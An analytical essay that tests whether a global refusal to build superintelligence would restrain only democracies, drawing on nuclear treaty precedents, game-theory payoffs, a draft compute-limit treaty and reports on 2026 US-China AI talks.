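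## Whether a global decision would bind only democracies

Suppose a global citizens' assembly, a world poll and the UN General Assembly all gave the same answer, that nobody may build superintelligence. No court could enforce it in the countries with the leading AI companies, so their governments would decide whether to obey. This leads to an objection:

1. A verdict without legal force can influence a government only through elections, courts, the press and campaigns.
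2. Democratic governments have to answer to these, so the verdict would restrain them.
3. Authoritarian governments do not, so the verdict would leave them free.
4. Therefore, a global "no" would stop democracies from building superintelligence and let authoritarian states build it alone.

The objection applies only to a refusal, since a decision to permit superintelligence would restrain nobody. If the objection is right, a refusal could be worse than no vote, because it would leave the technology to the governments whose people have least control over them. A refusal that bound only democracies might not gain much time either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that sets out a draft treaty, estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if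 the United States paused alone, and that the next country might need a couple of years if only the United States and China paused.

### Whether democracies would obey

Democratic governments often ignore what most of their citizens want, partly because a single issue rarely decides an election. In 1999, polls found that about four in five Americans supported a treaty banning nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Around 2020, polls commissioned by campaigners in six NATO countries found majorities for joining a treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether, but none of the six has joined.

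Courts would not help much to enforce a global vote, because the vote would not itself be law. An American judge could not halt the training of an AI model merely because an assembly in Geneva had voted against it. If Congress turned the vote into law, companies could ask the courts to strike the law down, so courts might even restrain a government that wanted to obey.

The United States, which leads in AI, may be the country that refuses. In November 2026, at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump said that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (His administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI.) No election can remove Trump before his term ends in two years. Some members of Congress disagree with him, including Representative Yassamin Ansari,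 a Democrat, whom VOA quotes calling for a ban on artificial superintelligence that "can't wait until 2027", but Trump could veto a ban.

Xi Jinping sounded more willing than Trump to accept limits. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report, sets Trump's speech beside Xi's call on the same day for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control. Xi's call does not commit China to anything, and he risks little by making it while Washington refuses. Still, the two leaders' statements are nearly the opposite of what the objection predicts.

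### Whether authoritarian governments are free to build

Authoritarian governments sometimes give way to public anger. China abandoned most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, within weeks of protests in several cities, though the restrictions were also damaging the economy and failing to contain the virus. Foreign criticism can matter as well. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the following year. But the government had no stake in that experiment, and it has made AI a national priority, so it would be much less likely to give way on AI.

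Other pressures do not depend on public opinion. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes American limits on the chips China can buy, including new restrictions on renting them in overseas data centres. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, though he has an interest in saying so. A ruling party that wants to keep power also has good reason to fear a system nobody can control.

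An authoritarian government could stop a project by decree, without waiting for a legislature, but it could also restart the project in secret. In the United States, reporters and employees might expose a hidden project. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have already called on Washington to back an international slowdown, according to Landemore and Tang. A Chinese engineer who revealed a state project could go to prison. A better version of the objection is therefore that the world would find it harder to tell whether an authoritarian state was keeping its word. This version does not assume that democracies obey the public.

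### Two nuclear treaties

A treaty can bind governments that do not answer to their voters, but only if those governments join it. Two treaties on nuclear weapons differ widely on who must join before they take effect.

| | Nuclear ban treaty | Nuclear test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 2017, by 122 votes to 1 | 1996, by 158 votes to 3 |
| Takes effect | After any 50 states ratify | After all 44 named states ratify |
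| In force | Since January 2021 | Never |
| States still missing | All nine that have nuclear weapons | Nine of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia |

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to develop, possess or use these weapons. It had 74 members in September 2025, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it. A nuclear-armed state may join if it commits to eliminating its arsenal. Under the treaty text in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the members would appoint an international authority to verify that the elimination was irreversible. The treaty has no nuclear-armed members, so the authority would have no arsenals to inspect.

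The states that have stayed out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons include the United States, Britain and France as well as Russia, China and North Korea. Having nuclear weapons predicts refusal far better than type of government does. If a ban followed the same pattern for superintelligence, it would bind the countries that could not build superintelligence and leave out the two leading ones, the United States and China.

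Without the nuclear-armed states, the treaty's members have concentrated on what they can do themselves. In *Defining Success at the First Review Conference*, Brown (2026) discusses the treaty's articles on helping victims of nuclear weapons and cleaning up contaminated land, and asks members to agree on who will pay. This work is useful, but it does not remove any warheads. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, counted 55 members and 31 observer states at the treaty's meeting in March 2025, so about a quarter of the members did not attend. The review conference is scheduled for 30 November to 4 December 2026 (Reaching Critical Will, *First Review Conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*), and its outcome is not yet known.

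The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was meant to avoid this problem. It cannot take effect until 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it, so none of them has to give up testing under the treaty while another stays free to test. But this also means that any of them can block it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

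Even so, the test ban has probably restrained nuclear-armed states more than the nuclear ban has. The United States last exploded a nuclear device in 1992 and China in 1996, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea announced any tests. The treaty's organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean explosions. States that had already tested extensively also had little to gain from more tests. A government that expected superintelligence to determine who leads the world would give up much more by forgoing it, and training an AI model produces no seismic waves that distant stations could detect.

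Restraint without a treaty in force is also easy to reverse. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states insisted on language supporting the test ban despite American opposition, but a dispute between the United States and Iran kept the conference from agreeing on a final document, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*.

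If a treaty banning superintelligence takes effect among whichever countries join, the countries that matter most can stay out. If it requires ratification by every country that might matter, any one of them can delay it indefinitely. The risk of delay grows with the number of countries required. If each country had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 90% for two countries but only about 10% for 44.

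### The stag hunt in numbers

Landemore and Tang's case for a slowdown without coercion rests on a comparison with the stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only for fear that somebody else will.

In the comparison, the stag is AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead a country can gain by racing on. Some invented payoffs illustrate the argument. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff, and the second is China's.

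| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| The United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the United States thinks that China will pace with probability *p*, then pacing earns it 4*p* on average, and racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds. China's calculation is the same. Two governments that both prefer a shared slowdown could still race if each thinks there is only an even chance that the other will hold back.

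If racing against a country that paces earned 5 instead of 3, racing would earn 2 + 3*p* on average, which is more than 4*p* whatever the value of *p*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it, because each government would race even if it were certain that the other would pace. Both would end up with 2 instead of 4.

Whether a lone lead is worth 3 or 5 depends partly on how dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is. Suppose winning alone is worth 5 if the system stays under control and 0 if it does not. A 10% risk of losing control lowers the average to 4.5, which is still more than the 4 from a shared slowdown. Racing alone becomes the worse choice only when the risk exceeds 20%. If the government regards losing control as far worse than falling behind and scores it at −20, that threshold drops to 4%. Two officials who agree on the risk could therefore disagree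 about which game they are playing, because they score a loss of control differently.

### Which game Washington and Beijing are playing

The American government does not appear to share Landemore and Tang's view that a joint slowdown is worth more than a lead. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump told reporters "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd also quotes Bessent, who says the United States "must stay ahead" and calls continued progress by American companies the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this would put the value of racing alone at 5 or more.

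China's payoffs are harder to judge and may differ from America's. China is behind, so a shared slowdown would spare it an American victory, while the United States would give up a lead. China could therefore be in a stag hunt while the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma. Xi's calls for coordination fit this reading, but they also fit a plan to slow the United States and catch up. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If it did catch up, its interest in a slowdown might disappear.

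Statements like these are weak evidence of what either government would do, since leaders emphasize a race when they want funding and cooperation when they want to look responsible. But the statements do not support the view that mistrust is the only problem, because officials, at least in Washington, publicly describe winning as better than a shared slowdown.

### What a verdict could change without verification

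An assembly's verdict could change the American payoffs. Suppose a global "no" made voters angry enough to lower the American government's payoff from racing by 3 points. Racing alone would then be worth 2 instead of 5, and racing alongside China would be worth −1. The United States would therefore choose to pace, regardless of what China did.

If the United States committed to slowing down, China's response would depend on its own payoffs. If a shared slowdown were worth 4 to each country and racing alone were worth 5 to China, China would race and the United States would get 0, as the objection predicts. If racing alone were worth only 3, China would do better to slow down too. This second case is a stag hunt, where a democracy's public commitment can help because its rival no longer has to wonder what it will do. The objection is therefore strongest if China prefers winning to a shared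 slowdown.

Public pressure might also be weaker. If it made racing only 1.5 points worse for the American government, that government would want to do whatever China did, and would pace only if it thought China was more likely than not to do the same. An assembly might persuade each government that the other's people wanted a slowdown, but it could not tell American officials what was happening inside Chinese data centres, so they still would not know whether China was likely to pace.

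Inspection could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose a country that paces has a one-half chance of catching a cheat early enough to start racing again, which would leave both with 2. Racing against a pacer then earns the average of 5 and 2, or 3.5, which is less than the 4 from pacing together. With these payoffs, any chance of detection above one-third is enough. A public verdict could give governments a reason to accept inspectors, but it could not detect cheating.

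### Promises that depend on other promises

A conditional commitment is a promise that takes effect only when named others have made the same promise. For example, Congress could pass a law that would ban superintelligence once China had an equivalent ban open to inspection. If China never agreed, American companies would lose nothing. In the game, a government that promises to pace only if the other does cannot end up with 0 by pacing alone. At worst, neither promise takes effect and both race as before.

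This answers the objection, because a democracy would never have to stop alone. It also affects what organisers should ask the public. Someone might oppose stopping if China continues but support it if China stops too. Polling people on both cases would show how much support depends on what other countries do, and a government could not dismiss support for a joint stop by saying it would mean surrender.

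A conditional promise may never take effect, because its condition may not be met. Before the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, the European Union promised to raise its target for cutting emissions by 2020 from 20% to 30% if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It decided that they had not, and kept the target at 20%. A country can also break its promise after it takes effect. Once both countries have stopped, each is as tempted as before to earn 5 by restarting in secret, so compliance still has to be verified.

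Governments can also have a treaty take effect once countries with a set share of the activity have joined, instead of naming the countries that must join. The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect once at least 55 parties with at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined, which took less than a year. A ban on superintelligence could use each country's share of advanced AI chips, with a threshold high enough to require both the United States and China. Smaller countries could not then block the ban, but the United States or China still could.

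The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty also depends on those two countries, which would be the first members of its governing council. The council could add others, but the researchers want few governments to have a say in changes so that it can respond quickly. They expect most countries to join in return for security and access to AI, with sanctions for some that refuse. The coalition would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

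- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and the United States and China could each verify compliance independently. The draft treaty also restricts research that could make training much more efficient, because a limit on computing would otherwise become less effective each year. The treaty would be much more likely to bind the Chinese government than a public verdict alone, since the government would face inspectors and sanctions as well as public opinion.

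The treaty is a weaker answer to the problem of consent, because two governments would hold most of the power and one of them does not face free elections. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist and that the United States would lose its lead under it. A public verdict might help create that will in America, where voters can replace a government that refuses to negotiate.

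The bills in Congress and the British Parliament would instead impose a ban at home before any international agreement, so the objection applies fully to them. If the six-month estimate is right, an American ban might gain little time unless China followed, though a British ban would give up much less because Britain is not in the lead.

Britain's government has a looser plan. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree an AI safety pact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. An unnamed source familiar with the discussions compares the approach to a coalition of the willing. Few people know what the pact would contain, and it would need American and Chinese approval to work. Without that approval, it would lack the countries it most needs, like the nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed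 state has joined.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have begun official talks on AI. Trump and Xi agreed to start the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place that September as part of trade talks in the United States.

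During Xi's state visit later that month, the two sides announced that the talks would continue in November and that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Xinhua, China's state news agency, refers only to AI. Despite the American name, the talks are not necessarily about whether to build superintelligence.

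Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said that each side would be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents, and that they expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Neither plan would limit what a company may build. Shared testing methods could still be useful later, because two governments that measure a model's abilities differently will struggle to agree on a limit.

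Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding therefore lacks the assurance that a stag hunt requires. It also covers only military uses of AI, so either country could honour it while racing to superintelligence.

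The United States had tightened its chip restrictions days before that meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session of the dialogue would be on 27 November, but no account of that session is known. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

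McGuire thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship can support. Modest arrangements have sometimes come before real limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a crisis hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial nuclear test ban that August, but they had already been negotiating over tests for years. No comparable negotiation on superintelligence is known.

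Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, both governments would have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Any verified limit on superintelligence would need similar reporting rules, since a government must know what its companies are doing before it can show a rival.
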